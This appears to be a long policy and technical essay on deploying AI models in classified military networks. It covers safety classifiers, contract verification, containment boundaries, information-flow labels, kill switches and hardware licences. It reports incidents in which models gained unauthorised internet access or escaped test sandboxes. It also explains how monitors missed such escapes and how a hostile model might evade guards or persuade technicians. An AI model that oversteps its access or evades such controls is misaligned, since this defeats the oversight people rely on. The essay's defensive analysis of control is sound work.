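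Updates matter because users keep finding new wordings that get past a classifier. An 8 GB classifier takes about 80 seconds to transfer over a 1-gigabit link, so approval is the slow part. If the military tests each new classifier as thoroughly as a new model, a trick the developer has blocked for the public could keep working in the enclave for three months. If updates go in untested, the developer can change mid-operation what the system will answer, which is the power Michael accused Anthropic of having. An air defence unit would find an update that mistakenly blocked every question about missiles as bad as a shutdown.

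As a reasonable compromise, the military could keep a few hundred typical prompts that the system must still answer, test each update on them, and install it the same day if it passes. The developer would then decide what goes into the safeguards, but only as long as the military kept installing the updates.

The updates also need suitable training examples. A classifier trained on public conversations may misjudge military ones. One trained on secret prompts would probably be secret itself, so the developer would have to train and store it inside the enclave, with cleared staff and extra computers.

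Someone also has to decide whether the classifier can block an answer or only report it. OpenAI's classifiers could block the larger model from taking specific actions, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* Blocking enforces the limit, but it lets software with no information about the battle overrule its users. Reporting doesn't interfere with anyone's work, but it prevents harm only if someone acts on the report. A developer could sensibly ask to block a few kinds of request that hardly any officer has a good reason to make, such as requests for instructions for making a nerve agent, and only report the rest.

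### Checking a limit when the evidence is secret

In a memo to employees dated 27 February, which The Information published, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" and much of the two parties' messaging "just straight up lies", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court did not describe his technical reasons, and he was writing about a rival hours after the Pentagon had cut off his own company.

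OpenAI does not seem to have answered the memo directly. Its post, published before the memo was public, made nearly the opposite complaint, that other AI companies had weakened their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. This is a fair criticism of Claude Gov, whose monitor cannot block anything, although it also has whatever safeguards Anthropic trained into the model.

There is good reason to doubt that classifiers can enforce limits like these, because whether a use is allowed often depends on facts outside the conversation. Suppose an analyst gives a model the locations of 4,000 phones and asks which of them met at a certain address. This is foreign intelligence if the phones belong to a militia abroad, and domestic surveillance if they belong to protesters in Ohio. The analyst may have replaced the place names with codes, and need not mention where the data came from. Limits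 on weapons are even harder to enforce, because a model that ranks targets produces the same list whether an officer studies it for an hour or a program sends it straight to a drone.

Cleared staff are probably the most valuable part of OpenAI's plan because they can ask where the data came from and watch what happens to the list. But under the contract amendment, the engineers are there to help the military use the system, and a person whose job is to help a unit may be reluctant to investigate it. It is also unclear what the safety researchers "in the loop" are entitled to see.

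Even an engineer who found a clear breach could describe it only to people with the right clearance and a need to know. Those people might include a government inspector and a few colleagues, but probably not most of OpenAI's board. The directors would have to decide whether to end a valuable contract over something nobody could explain to them. The department could also deny the breach, and it would hold most of the evidence.

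The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on an unclassified report, perhaps a quarterly statement of how many cases the cleared reviewers examined and whether they found a breach. The board could then act without learning any secrets, but only if the department had promised to release the report even when the reviewers found a breach.

OpenAI's claim that its setup would let it "independently verify" its red lines is too strong, because its staff's clearances, their access to records and the route for updates all depend on the department. With the department's cooperation, OpenAI could still check a good deal.

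### What Congress has asked

Members of Congress could do some of this checking, but they have had trouble getting even the contracts. On 6 July Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of all eight agreements by 20 July, in unclassified form as far as possible. She asked whether the terms were identical, whether the department had offered any company narrower language than it offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's text had changed between 28 February and 1 May. She also asked about the safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the use of AI to select targets, and whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance, which the word "intentionally" leaves open in OpenAI's clause.

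No reply appears to be public. On 29 October, the senior minority members of two House committees were still requesting a closed-door briefing on matters including vendor contracts and cybersecurity safeguards (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). The department may have answered Warren privately, but that would not help the public or the companies' uncleared staff.

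A bipartisan Senate bill would have the Secretary create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would apparently report to the department. That could help the military understand the models it has bought, but developers would learn nothing new about how the military uses them.

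## The case for containment outside the model: boundaries that close when they fail

The Department of War has to trust that no supplier tampered with a model before delivery, and a developer that wants lasting limits has to trust the department to keep installing its classifiers. The third position is that safety should rest on a *containment boundary*, an enforced limit on what the model can reach. This boundary consists of locked rooms, network equipment and access rules, which work the same way regardless of what the model does or what anyone has agreed to.

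*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, makes the strongest version of the argument for containment outside the model. It concerns *agents*, models that can act through other software, such as by opening files or running commands. Developers have long tried to train models to resist manipulation, first in image recognition and then in language models, but persistent attackers still get through. The researchers therefore recommend treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats any program it runs.

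A separate program, the *reference monitor*, compares each of the agent's requests with a written policy and permits or blocks it. The monitor must receive every request, and the model must not be able to alter the monitor. The policy should give the agent only the access its task needs. If these conditions hold, the monitor blocks an unauthorized attempt to send out a file whether an intruder tricked the model, the model made a mistake, or somebody trained a backdoor into its weights.

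A boundary outside the model partly answers the government's best argument against Anthropic, that a developer could hide a behaviour in a model before delivery. The boundary can't detect the behaviour, but it can stop the model from sending secrets out or deleting files. It doesn't help if the hidden behaviour is to give wrong answers, because a boundary that is working perfectly would still let an analyst receive a report that a full harbour is empty.

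The boundary also requires trust in the people who run it. The monitor, the operating system and the policy must all be correct, and in an enclave the people who maintain them answer to the military. A developer that doubts the military's promises gains little from a boundary that the military's administrators can widen. The military gains more, because it can rely less on the developer's account of the model.

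### Five layers, from the room inwards

Builders can set limits at several distances from the model, and each limit can fail in at least three ways.

| Layer | Power fails | Software crashes | Someone sets it up wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked room | The door stays locked from outside | Badges stop working | A former employee's badge still works |
| One-way link | Data stops | Data stops, or the receiver loses it | An ordinary cable runs beside the link |
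| Network rules | Traffic stops, unless the device has a bypass | Traffic stops, if there is no other route | One broad rule lets everything through |
| Host isolation | The model and agent stop | The agent loses its files and connections | The agent can open a folder it should not |
| Permissions for tools and data | Tools receive no approvals | Tools receive no approvals | A tool's account can reach too much |

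A good design can make all five layers close after a power cut or a crash. But a mistake in the settings usually opens a layer, and users have no reason to complain because everything keeps working.

In a fail-secure door lock, a spring holds the bolt shut and electricity pulls it back. The other layers should likewise need power, a working program or explicit permission to open, and should close without any of them. Physical access to the room matters even when the network is secure, because a visitor with a phone and a spare cable can create a connection that bypasses every firewall.

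A typical data diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other. The sensor cannot transmit, so no software fault can reverse the flow. If the receiver of an outward diode crashes, the secrets stay protected, but the enclave gets no error message and may go on sending logs that nobody is storing.

Network rules should *deny by default*, meaning that a firewall allows only listed connections and drops everything else. If an administrator forgets to list a useful connection, it fails and the administrator soon finds out. If the firewall instead allowed everything except a list of banned connections, a forgotten entry would leave a hole that might go unnoticed. Denying by default therefore makes forgotten entries, a common kind of misconfiguration, fail closed too, though it does not help against an entry that is too broad.

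The firewall also has to block traffic when it fails, as NIST's control SC-7(18) requires of boundary devices. Some network devices contain a *bypass relay*, which joins the incoming and outgoing cables when the power fails so that users keep their connection. An office may want that, but in an enclave it would let traffic cross the boundary unfiltered. Traffic can also pass unfiltered during a restart if a machine turns on its network connection before loading its firewall rules.

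Host isolation limits what a program can do on the computer where it runs. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a version for health care in which each AI agent runs in a container, a package with a restricted view of the machine. A program called gVisor intercepts every request the agent makes to the operating system. If somebody tricks the agent into running a malicious command, the damage should stay inside the container. The interception adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, at most about 1% of the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to respond. If gVisor crashes, the agent should stop, since it has no other route to the operating system.

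The agent and the model can also run on different machines. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a test data centre where the agent runs in a container on its own virtual network and the model runs on a separate virtual machine. An agent that escaped from its container would still have to cross a network boundary to reach the weights.

Permissions for tools and data are the innermost layer. Suppose an agent asks the reference monitor for approval and gets no reply within five seconds. If the programmer treated the timeout as approval, a crashed monitor would open every tool at once. It is safer for each tool to require a fresh, signed approval before it acts, because a crashed monitor cannot sign anything.

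These permissions are hard to get right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on AI products. In all eleven, information flowed somewhere it should not have, and in six the agent had more access than it needed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly exempted one for testing network connections.

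A payroll program does the same job every month, so an administrator can write its permissions once. But an analyst's AI assistant may translate a letter and then search a database of ships. A policy broad enough for both tasks gives the assistant more access than either needs, and writing a reliable new policy for each request is still a research problem.

### No reading up, no writing down

Permission to open a file does not settle what may happen to its contents afterwards. Armed forces met this problem long before language models. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out a mathematical model of a secure computer, and two rules from their work still carry their names:

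- **No reading up:** a user or program may not read anything above its own level.
- **No writing down:** a user or program may not write anything to a level below its own.

The first rule is ordinary secrecy, while the second mainly protects against software. An officer with a Top Secret clearance knows not to copy a Top Secret paragraph into a Secret report, but a program running for the officer might do it through a fault or on an intruder's instructions. The second rule blocks the copying without anyone having to decide whether the program can be trusted, so it suits a model that nobody fully understands.

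Let Secret be level 1 and Top Secret level 2. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance asks an assistant to compare a Secret report on a harbour with a Top Secret assessment of the same harbour.

1. The assistant reads the Secret report, and the system labels the conversation 1.
2. It reads the Top Secret assessment. The conversation takes the higher of the two labels: max(1, 2) = 2.
3. The assistant writes its comparison, which inherits the label 2 and is therefore Top Secret.
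4. The analyst asks it to save the comparison in a Secret folder. The folder's level is 1, which is lower than 2, so the system blocks the save.
5. The analyst chooses a Top Secret folder. Its level is 2, so the save goes through.

The block applies even if every sentence in the comparison comes from the Secret report. A model mixes everything in its prompt, and nobody has a reliable way to trace which parts of an answer came from which document. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that, for now, a system has to treat the output as carrying the labels of every input. Otherwise the assistant could remove a secret document's label by summarising it, a risk that *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) also describes.

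Real labels often include compartments as well as levels. For a label with level ℓ and a set of compartments C, label *a* dominates label *b* if:

ℓ(a) ≥ ℓ(b) and C(b) ⊆ C(a)

The ⊆ sign means that every compartment in *b* is also in *a*. A program may read a file if the program's label dominates the file's, and may write to a file if the file's label dominates the program's. If the harbour report belonged to a compartment called Anchor and the assessment to one called Lantern, the comparison would be labelled Top Secret in both compartments, so it could not go in a Top Secret folder for Lantern alone.

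*Flowsh* (2026), which applies these ideas to an agent that runs commands, also lets a label be a list of authorised readers. If Ana, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read an answer based on both.

*SPA* (2026) describes how a system can enforce such labels on an agent. The software combines the labels of everything the model has read into one label for the whole conversation, and checks each tool call against it. Inference does not change the weights, so the Top Secret label applies to the conversation and not permanently to the model. But the keys and values the server stores for that conversation are computed from Top Secret text, so the server must not reuse them in a conversation at a lower level.

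Labels can only rise during a conversation, so an analyst who opens a Top Secret file cannot later save a Secret memo from the same conversation. Starting a new conversation solves that case. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a more flexible method that uses two models. A quarantined model reads the restricted material, while a planning model receives only a reference to the result. The planner could move a Top Secret summary to the right folder without reading it. The security argument depends on the planner being trustworthy, so this design would not satisfy someone who fears that the planner has a backdoor.

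Some information eventually has to move to a less classified network. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) lets a second model examine a proposed output and release it if it seems unrelated to the protected records. The mathematical guarantee then has an exception for cases in which the second model wrongly answers "safe", so containment again depends on a model's behaviour, which it was supposed to avoid. In a classified network, a human reviewer or an approved cross-domain solution usually decides what to release. Both can make mistakes, but a model's approval alone is not enough to release an answer.

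The two rules also protect only secrecy. A Top Secret assistant is allowed to read an unclassified letter captured from an enemy, because that is reading down, but the letter may contain hidden instructions for the assistant. *SPA* therefore adds a second label, for trustworthiness, so that text from a doubtful source cannot influence actions that require a reliable source.

### enclawed, a framework with warnings or refusals

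*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes software that puts several of these controls around an AI assistant. The software is a modified version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects language models to dozens of chat services and other tools. Metere's consulting firm released the main framework for free and sells a separate commercial product built on it.

The threat model is limited to one person who uses one assistant inside a protected enclave and holds the highest clearance that applies there. The software must run only local models, never contact the internet, follow the Bell-LaPadula rules, encrypt what it stores and log every interaction with the model. Any departure from these requirements should be "a hard, loud failure". An assistant shared by hundreds of analysts with different clearances would be a harder problem.

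An administrator chooses one of two modes before the program starts, and nobody can change it until the program restarts.

| Event | Open mode | Enclaved mode |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant contacts a service that is not on the approved list | Allows it | Blocks it |
| An add-on has no valid signature | Warns and loads it | Refuses to load it |
| An outside tool server cannot prove its identity | Warns | Refuses the connection |
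| The program starts | Does not check for approved encryption unless told to | Checks for approved encryption by default |
| Someone tries to replace the list of trusted signers after the start | Allows it | Blocks it |

Metere lists the open mode as the default. An administrator who forgot to choose a mode would get warnings where the enclave needed refusals, and the assistant would seem to work normally. This default is hard to reconcile with the demand for loud failures. For classified work, a safer program would refuse to start until someone chose a mode.

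The paper also departs from one of its own principles. It argues that designers should delete dangerous add-ons from the software, so that the unsafe state is "*unreachable* rather than merely *unselected*", but the current version still includes add-ons for internet services. In enclaved mode, the software blocks them because they lack signatures. This is a reasonable control, but it depends on the signature check working and on the administrator having chosen the right mode.

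The network guard checks each address before the assistant connects. By default, the enclaved mode permits three standard ranges of private addresses, the kind that organisations use on internal networks. Together they contain:

16,777,216 + 1,048,576 + 65,536 = 17,891,328 addresses

None of these addresses is on the public internet, so the default helps keep the assistant offline. But inside an air-gapped cloud, almost every machine might have such an address. Metere expects organisations to substitute their own narrower range, and the framework can also limit each add-on to the addresses it declares.

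The guard runs inside the same program as the assistant. If that program crashes, both should stop, but a separate program the assistant started earlier could keep running without the guard. Metere acknowledges that the guard does not cover separate programs or some low-level code, and tells operators of classified enclaves to add operating system controls and perhaps a one-way link.

The audit trail is a tamper-evident hash chain. During development, two simultaneous events could produce records with the same previous hash and break the chain, so the program now writes records one at a time. An attacker could also hide a line break in a message to make one record look like two, so the program now replaces such characters. Because deleting the last records leaves no trace in the chain, Metere recommends sending copies to a separate machine or to storage that nobody can overwrite.

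People can pause an agent, stop it or require approval for certain actions. A stop takes effect only when the agent's program reaches a checkpoint. This avoids leaving a task half done, but an agent stuck between checkpoints keeps running. The software can also undo some recent actions. By default, it uses up to half of the computer's memory to store instructions for reversing them, and discards the oldest when that space is full.

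Metere reports that all 356 tests pass. Of these, 261 test individual parts, including 82 that check that the software matches the paper's own description of it. The other 95 simulate attacks, such as forging signatures, editing the log and trying to get round the network guard. The tests exposed ten defects, which Metere fixed before publication.

The whole set takes about one second, which is far too short for a large language model to do real work. Metere reports no trial in a working enclave and no independent attempt to break in. The framework also leaves identity checks, approved encryption, cross-domain transfers and building security to whoever installs it, and it has no official accreditation. The framework is good evidence that a small team can build many of these controls, but not that a military could rely on them.

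### Guillotine, a boundary built for a hostile model

*enclawed* mainly controls an assistant's data and connections. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) starts from the harsher assumption that the model itself may be trying to escape. The model might study the software around it for weaknesses, or persuade a technician to change the hardware. *Guillotine* proposes a new kind of *hypervisor*, the software that controls what another system can do with a computer.

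An ordinary hypervisor often shares a processor with the programs it controls, so a program can time its own operations to work out what else the processor has been doing. Mickens and colleagues would run the model's code on some processor cores and the hypervisor on others, each group with its own memory. The model's cores would have no wires to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores could pause the model, inspect its memory and prevent it from adding new code.

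The model would have no direct access to networks, disks or even accelerators. It would place a request in a small area of shared memory, and the hypervisor would examine the request and carry it out if it was acceptable. A *misbehaviour detector* would look for signs of danger and could ask for tighter isolation. There would be six levels:

| Level | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model sends and receives data through monitored channels |
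| 2. Probation | The hypervisor restricts some channels or records more |
| 3. Severed | The model loses every channel, but its cores stay on for inspection |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the cables |
| 5. Decapitation | The cables suffer physical damage, so people must replace them |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the machines |

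The three harshest levels are kill switches that act on power, cables and machines. If the hypervisor fails one of its own checks, it restarts into the offline level. The hypervisor and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, called heartbeats, and the system goes offline if either stops receiving them. An intruder who cut the link between them would therefore shut the model down. Going offline also erases the contents of ordinary memory, so investigators would learn more from a model that was only severed.

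Seven administrators share control of the console. Tightening the model's isolation takes three votes, and relaxing it takes five. If the model won over four administrators, it still could not relax its isolation, and the other three could still tighten it. The model would need to win over a fifth administrator to relax its isolation or to prevent the others from tightening it.

Because the proposal currently requires only three votes for any stricter level, three mistaken or disloyal administrators could order the destruction of the data centre. An armed force would probably want to require more votes for levels that it cannot reverse. It could also give some seats to people outside the unit that uses the model, perhaps including a cleared employee of the developer, so that the boundary depends less on one organisation.

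Guillotine is a design from a research workshop, with no prototype or measurements. It needs special chips and a hypervisor mathematically proven correct. Other researchers have produced such proofs for small hypervisors, so the proof is difficult but realistic. Every request to use an accelerator would have to pass through the hypervisor, and the system's speed is unknown.

The biggest missing piece is the misbehaviour detector. Mickens and colleagues sketch several possibilities, including filters on prompts and answers and methods that examine the model's internal calculations, but they treat the detector as a black box that the rest of the system relies on. If the detector missed a dangerous action, the model would stay at the standard level with all its channels open. The heartbeats, the shared control and the motorised cable switches need no detector or new chips, so an enclave could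 adopt versions of them much sooner.

### When the declared boundary is not the real one

The main practical objection to containment outside the model is that a planned boundary may not be in place. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The instructions described the tests as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, though it describes secure infrastructure as "only one of several necessary layers of defense".

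Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open path until July, although the earliest incident dates from January, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

These incidents happened in commercial test environments, where often only settings separated a model from the internet. A classified network with no outside cable is much harder to open by accident, so the incidents are weak evidence against a strict air gap. They are much stronger evidence about the layers inside an enclave, where the rules that keep an assistant out of another compartment or away from a weapons database are also settings. An error in those rules could go unnoticed for just as long.

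The design rule is that people must check isolation from outside, and keep checking it. "Outside" means using equipment and staff that do not depend on the settings they are testing. An administrator who reads the firewall's list of rules will see what the firewall should do, while a test connection shows what it does. A basic check could work like this:

1. A test machine takes the model's place on the network and tries to send a harmless marker across the boundary.
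2. A second machine on the far side listens for the marker. If the marker arrives, the boundary is open, and operators disconnect the model.
3. The test machine also tries a connection that the rules allow. If this fails too, the test machine may be broken, and its failure to cross the boundary proves nothing.
4. From time to time, staff turn off the firewall and the reference monitor to confirm that traffic and tools really do stop.

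The same test should cover forbidden folders and tools as well as network addresses. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. An enclave may run the same model for months, so its operators would need to repeat the check after every change to the network and at unannounced times in between.

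Several layers help only if they do not share the same mistake. Suppose each of three layers has a 1 in 100 chance of being open. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are open is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million

Now suppose an administrator configures all three from one template, and the template has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening them all. The risk becomes about a thousand times higher, and adding a fourth layer from the same template would barely reduce it. A participant in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) similarly argued that AI-written code and the AI-written safeguards around it need to be separate.

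The checks should also not rely on the model's own account of where it is. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the most serious incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A listening machine avoids this problem because it detects a forbidden marker regardless of the model's reasoning. Anthropic now also advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the first instruction still holds if the isolation fails.

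A boundary that passes every check can still have an unknown flaw. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, which a test of the settings would not have found. To look for such flaws, Anthropic recommends that evaluators ask the model to try to escape before the real work begins, under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The military could do the same with each new model before connecting it to secret files, since a more capable model may escape a boundary that contained its predecessor.

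## Kill switches and the case for building them into hardware

If a containment boundary fails in an enclave, someone on site or a mechanism already installed there has to stop the model. The table lists the six main methods, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Method | Who can trigger it | How fast it acts | Can people undo it? | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | An administrator of the server | About a second | Yes, by reloading the model in a few minutes | The weights, and any other program the model started |
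| Withdraw credentials | Whoever runs the enclave's accounts | Seconds, or hours if tools accept old permissions until they expire | Yes, in minutes | The model, which keeps running and answering |
| Cut the network | Network staff, or anyone who can reach the cable | Seconds | Yes, by reconnecting it | The model, and its access to its own machine |
| Cut the power | Anyone who can reach the breakers and backup batteries | Seconds | Yes, in minutes to hours | The weights on disk, but not the contents of memory |
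| Erase the keys that decrypt the weights | Whoever controls the key store, or a tamper sensor | Under a second for weights on disk | Only with a backup key or a new copy of the model | The decrypted copy in the accelerators' memory, until the power goes off |
| Disable the chip | Whoever can withhold its licence, or a tamper sensor | Days for a licence, almost at once for a sensor | Yes with a new licence, no if the chip is destroyed | The weights, which can run on other chips |

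When an agent misbehaves, it usually makes sense to withdraw its credentials and cut its network connection first. The agent can then do little harm outside its own machine, and investigators can still examine its memory. Ending the process may not stop the agent for long, because the software that manages groups of servers often restarts any program that stops. An administrator has to turn off automatic restarts first.

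Erasing keys is most useful when an enemy is about to capture a site. Overwriting 400 GB of weights at 2 GB per second takes over 3 minutes, while erasing the short key that decrypts them is almost instant. Staff also have to cut the power, because the copy running in memory is already decrypted.

None of these methods undoes what the model has already done. Suppose an agent makes two tool calls per second, an officer notices a problem after 90 seconds, and pulling the cable takes another 30. The agent has made 240 calls by then, and someone has to find and reverse them one by one. A switch that worked one second faster would have prevented only two of them. If another unit has already acted on a false message, nobody can reverse that.

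Copies of the model also survive, including the spare kept for rollback and those in other enclaves. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI system confined to data centres, but doubt that anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. This is a good reason to use the switch early, while the air gap is still intact.

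### Stopping when a signal fails to arrive

Most of these methods need a person to act, and that person may be injured, locked out or unaware of the problem. The heartbeats in *Guillotine* remove that need, because the system goes offline when they stop. A *heartbeat timer* counts down to shutdown, and each signal from a person or program resets the count.

Suppose a monitoring machine sends a signal every 10 seconds and the timer runs for 35 seconds. If the monitor crashes, the model stops 25 to 35 seconds later. Three signals in a row have to go missing before the model stops, so an occasional lost signal does no harm. With a 15-second timer, a single lost signal would stop it. If each of the day's 8,640 signals has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting lost, independently of the others:

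15-second timer: 8,640 × 0.001 ≈ 9 false stops per day

35-second timer: 8,640 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0000086 false stops per day, or one in about 300 years

The second figure is too optimistic because a broken cable stops every signal at once. But it shows why a heartbeat causes far fewer needless shutdowns if the system waits briefly before acting on missed signals.

The signal also has to be hard to fake. If every heartbeat is identical, an intruder can record one and keep replaying it. The timer can prevent this by issuing a new random number each time and accepting only a reply that signs that number. The timer should run on separate hardware that the model can't access, and it should control something the model needs, such as its power supply.

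A machine can also send heartbeats to the people responsible for it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that each accelerator could frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that people investigate any chip that stops sending it. This helps to reveal that someone has stolen the chip or opened its case, but it does not stop the chip from running.

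### Licences that run out

An offline licence is in effect a very slow heartbeat that a courier can deliver on a disk. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) presents a design that manufacturers could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in code that starts and manages them. The design was meant to make smuggled chips useless, but the same mechanism could work in an enclave.

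Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps of the chip's work. The chip records the licence number so that nobody can use the licence twice. It then subtracts each cycle from the allowance and halts when the allowance reaches zero. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last about seven days at 1.65 billion cycles per second.

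Because the chip counts its own ticks, an administrator cannot extend the licence by setting the server's clock back. But the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers down, so a site with unreliable electricity would need spare licences. An operator who saved up spares could keep running the chip long after the key holder stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that the regulator require proof that the chip has used its old licences before sending more.

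To see the trade-off, take a licence that lasts seven days from the date of issue. If the key holder decides to stop a system just after renewing its licence, the system can run for up to seven more days. If a legitimate site loses contact for ten days, its last licence covers at most seven of them:

shortest blackout = 10 − 7 = 3 days

The blackout lasts nearly all ten days if contact fails just before a renewal. If the site instead replaces its licence with a new seven-day one every day, the blackout lasts three to four days, but a revoked system can always run for another six or seven days, rather than three and a half on average. A 14-day licence would prevent the blackout but double the longest run after revocation. A one-day licence would stop a revoked system quickly but leave the legitimate site dark for at least nine days.

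Even a one-day licence expires too slowly to stop a model that is already doing damage, so staff on site should cut its connections or power. The licence is better suited to a stolen machine, or to a system whose operators ignore an order to stop. Somebody still has to discover the problem and decide not to renew the licence.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely. An answer that usually took 10 seconds would then take nearly 17 minutes. That might let staff recover their work, but it would be of little use to a commander who needed an answer quickly.

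### An off-switch spread across the chip

A software switch runs on the same machine as the programs it controls. An administrator can reinstall the server without the licence check, and a model with broad access to the operating system might find a way to disable it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) therefore want enforcement in hardware, below any layer that an AI system can alter.

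Building the switch into the chip also means that a field appliance captured by enemy troops will stop working when its licence runs out, even if its operators had no time to erase anything. This is probably the best military argument for hardware, since it doesn't depend on how dangerous anyone thinks AI models are.

Firmware is easier to attack than circuitry. An attacker with the chip on a workbench may be able to disturb its voltage at the moment it checks a signature, so that it accepts altered firmware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into the chip instead. They would work as follows:

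1. When the chip powers on, every block starts with an allowance of zero, so the chip cannot do useful work.
2. Each block generates a 128-bit random number as a challenge.
3. The chip collects these numbers, and its owner sends them to the key holder.
4. If the key holder approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for each number.
5. Each block checks its licence with a public key that is wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid and matches the block's own number, the block increases its allowance.
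6. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops a small but essential part of the chip, such as a circuit that adds numbers or routes data.

An old licence cannot be reused because it matches an old random number. The chip also holds no secret that would let an attacker forge a new one, since its public key can check signatures but cannot create them. An attacker would instead have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them, and repeat this on each chip.

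The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The engineering would cost more than the chip area, because leading chip designers would have to fit the blocks into their layouts and test them. A faulty block could also stop legitimate work.

Petrie also cautions that the random numbers require about 10 kB of outgoing data, which may worry operators of air-gapped data centres. At 16 bytes per number, 10 kB is enough for about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kB. Leaking a 400 GB model at 10 kB per week would take 40 million weeks. But 10 kB could easily hold a list of informants, and a security officer cannot distinguish an encrypted list from random numbers.

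One of Petrie's alternative designs might avoid this problem, although Petrie proposed it to avoid relying on hard-to-check random number generators. Each block would combine its own fixed number with a counter that goes up with every licence. The key holder could work out the next value in advance and send the licence through an inward data diode, with nothing coming back. Five years of daily licences would need about 2,000 bits of write-once memory per block. However, an attacker might be able to interfere with the high-voltage supply that writes those bits.

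The counter would also help after a power cut, because the site could keep the next licence in a safe and restart without contacting the key holder. Random challenges require a new exchange with the key holder at every restart. The key holder would have to accept that the site could still use the stored licence after being revoked.

### Hardware that checks what the chip is doing

An embedded off-switch checks only whether a chip has permission to run. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would also check whether the chip's work follows agreed rules. Petrie and Aarne describe two main parts. A *guarantee processor* would monitor the accelerator and apply the rules, and a *secure enclosure* would protect both from tampering.

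In their preferred design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can therefore block it. The processor could replace the network card, a part that other companies can build without redesigning the AI chip. Its design would be open so a suspicious government could inspect it for backdoors.

The enclosure might contain a fine electrical mesh whose electrical readings change if somebody drills through it. The device could then erase its keys, or destroy the chip with a burst of voltage or a small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. Destroying the chip might be reasonable for a stolen machine. But a unit under shellfire could lose its only server to a false alarm, so erasing the keys seems a better choice in the field.

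Authorised parties could update the rules after installation. Each licence would specify the oldest permitted version of the rules, and a chip with an older version would stop until its operator updated it. Petrie and Aarne point out that licences and updates can arrive by any channel, including a data diode.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss several military uses of these guarantees (flexHEGs). An air-gapped military data centre could prove to other governments that it was following an agreement on AI development, while sending out only a short signed statement. A drone could carry a flexHEG to show that it requires a human decision before certain actions.

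Aarne and Petrie call the drone proposal speculative. In a war, a drone's owner might replace the restricted chip with an ordinary one. Negotiators would also have to turn a phrase such as "human in the loop" into a rule that a processor can check. It is difficult to determine whether a chip is controlling a drone, and harder to determine whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

The data-centre version is more promising, and it might also help with the dispute between developers and the military. Petrie suggests that future licences could restrict a chip to particular weights or approved work. A developer might then receive a signed statement that the approved model and its safety classifier were running, without seeing any prompts. The developer could not tell from the statement whether an officer was using the model for something the contract forbade.

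### What exists in late 2026

No one has publicly demonstrated an AI accelerator with an embedded off-switch or a complete flexHEG. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of on-chip hardware restrictions as "low", meaning that the restrictions lacked functional prototypes. In April 2026, Ansari classified hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", a category for technically plausible ideas with no working prototype. In July, Ma and Forzani still described few hardware enforcement mechanisms beyond policy proposals and full-chip shutdown.

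Progress has been slower than some supporters hoped. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio hosts on a personal website, predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, given a consolidated research effort. One prototype exists, and it takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, according to Petrie and Aarne. Those measurements may help identify what the chip is doing, but the prototype is far from being able to control it.

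| Mechanism | State of development |
|---|---|
| Cutting power, networks or accounts | Ordinary practice |
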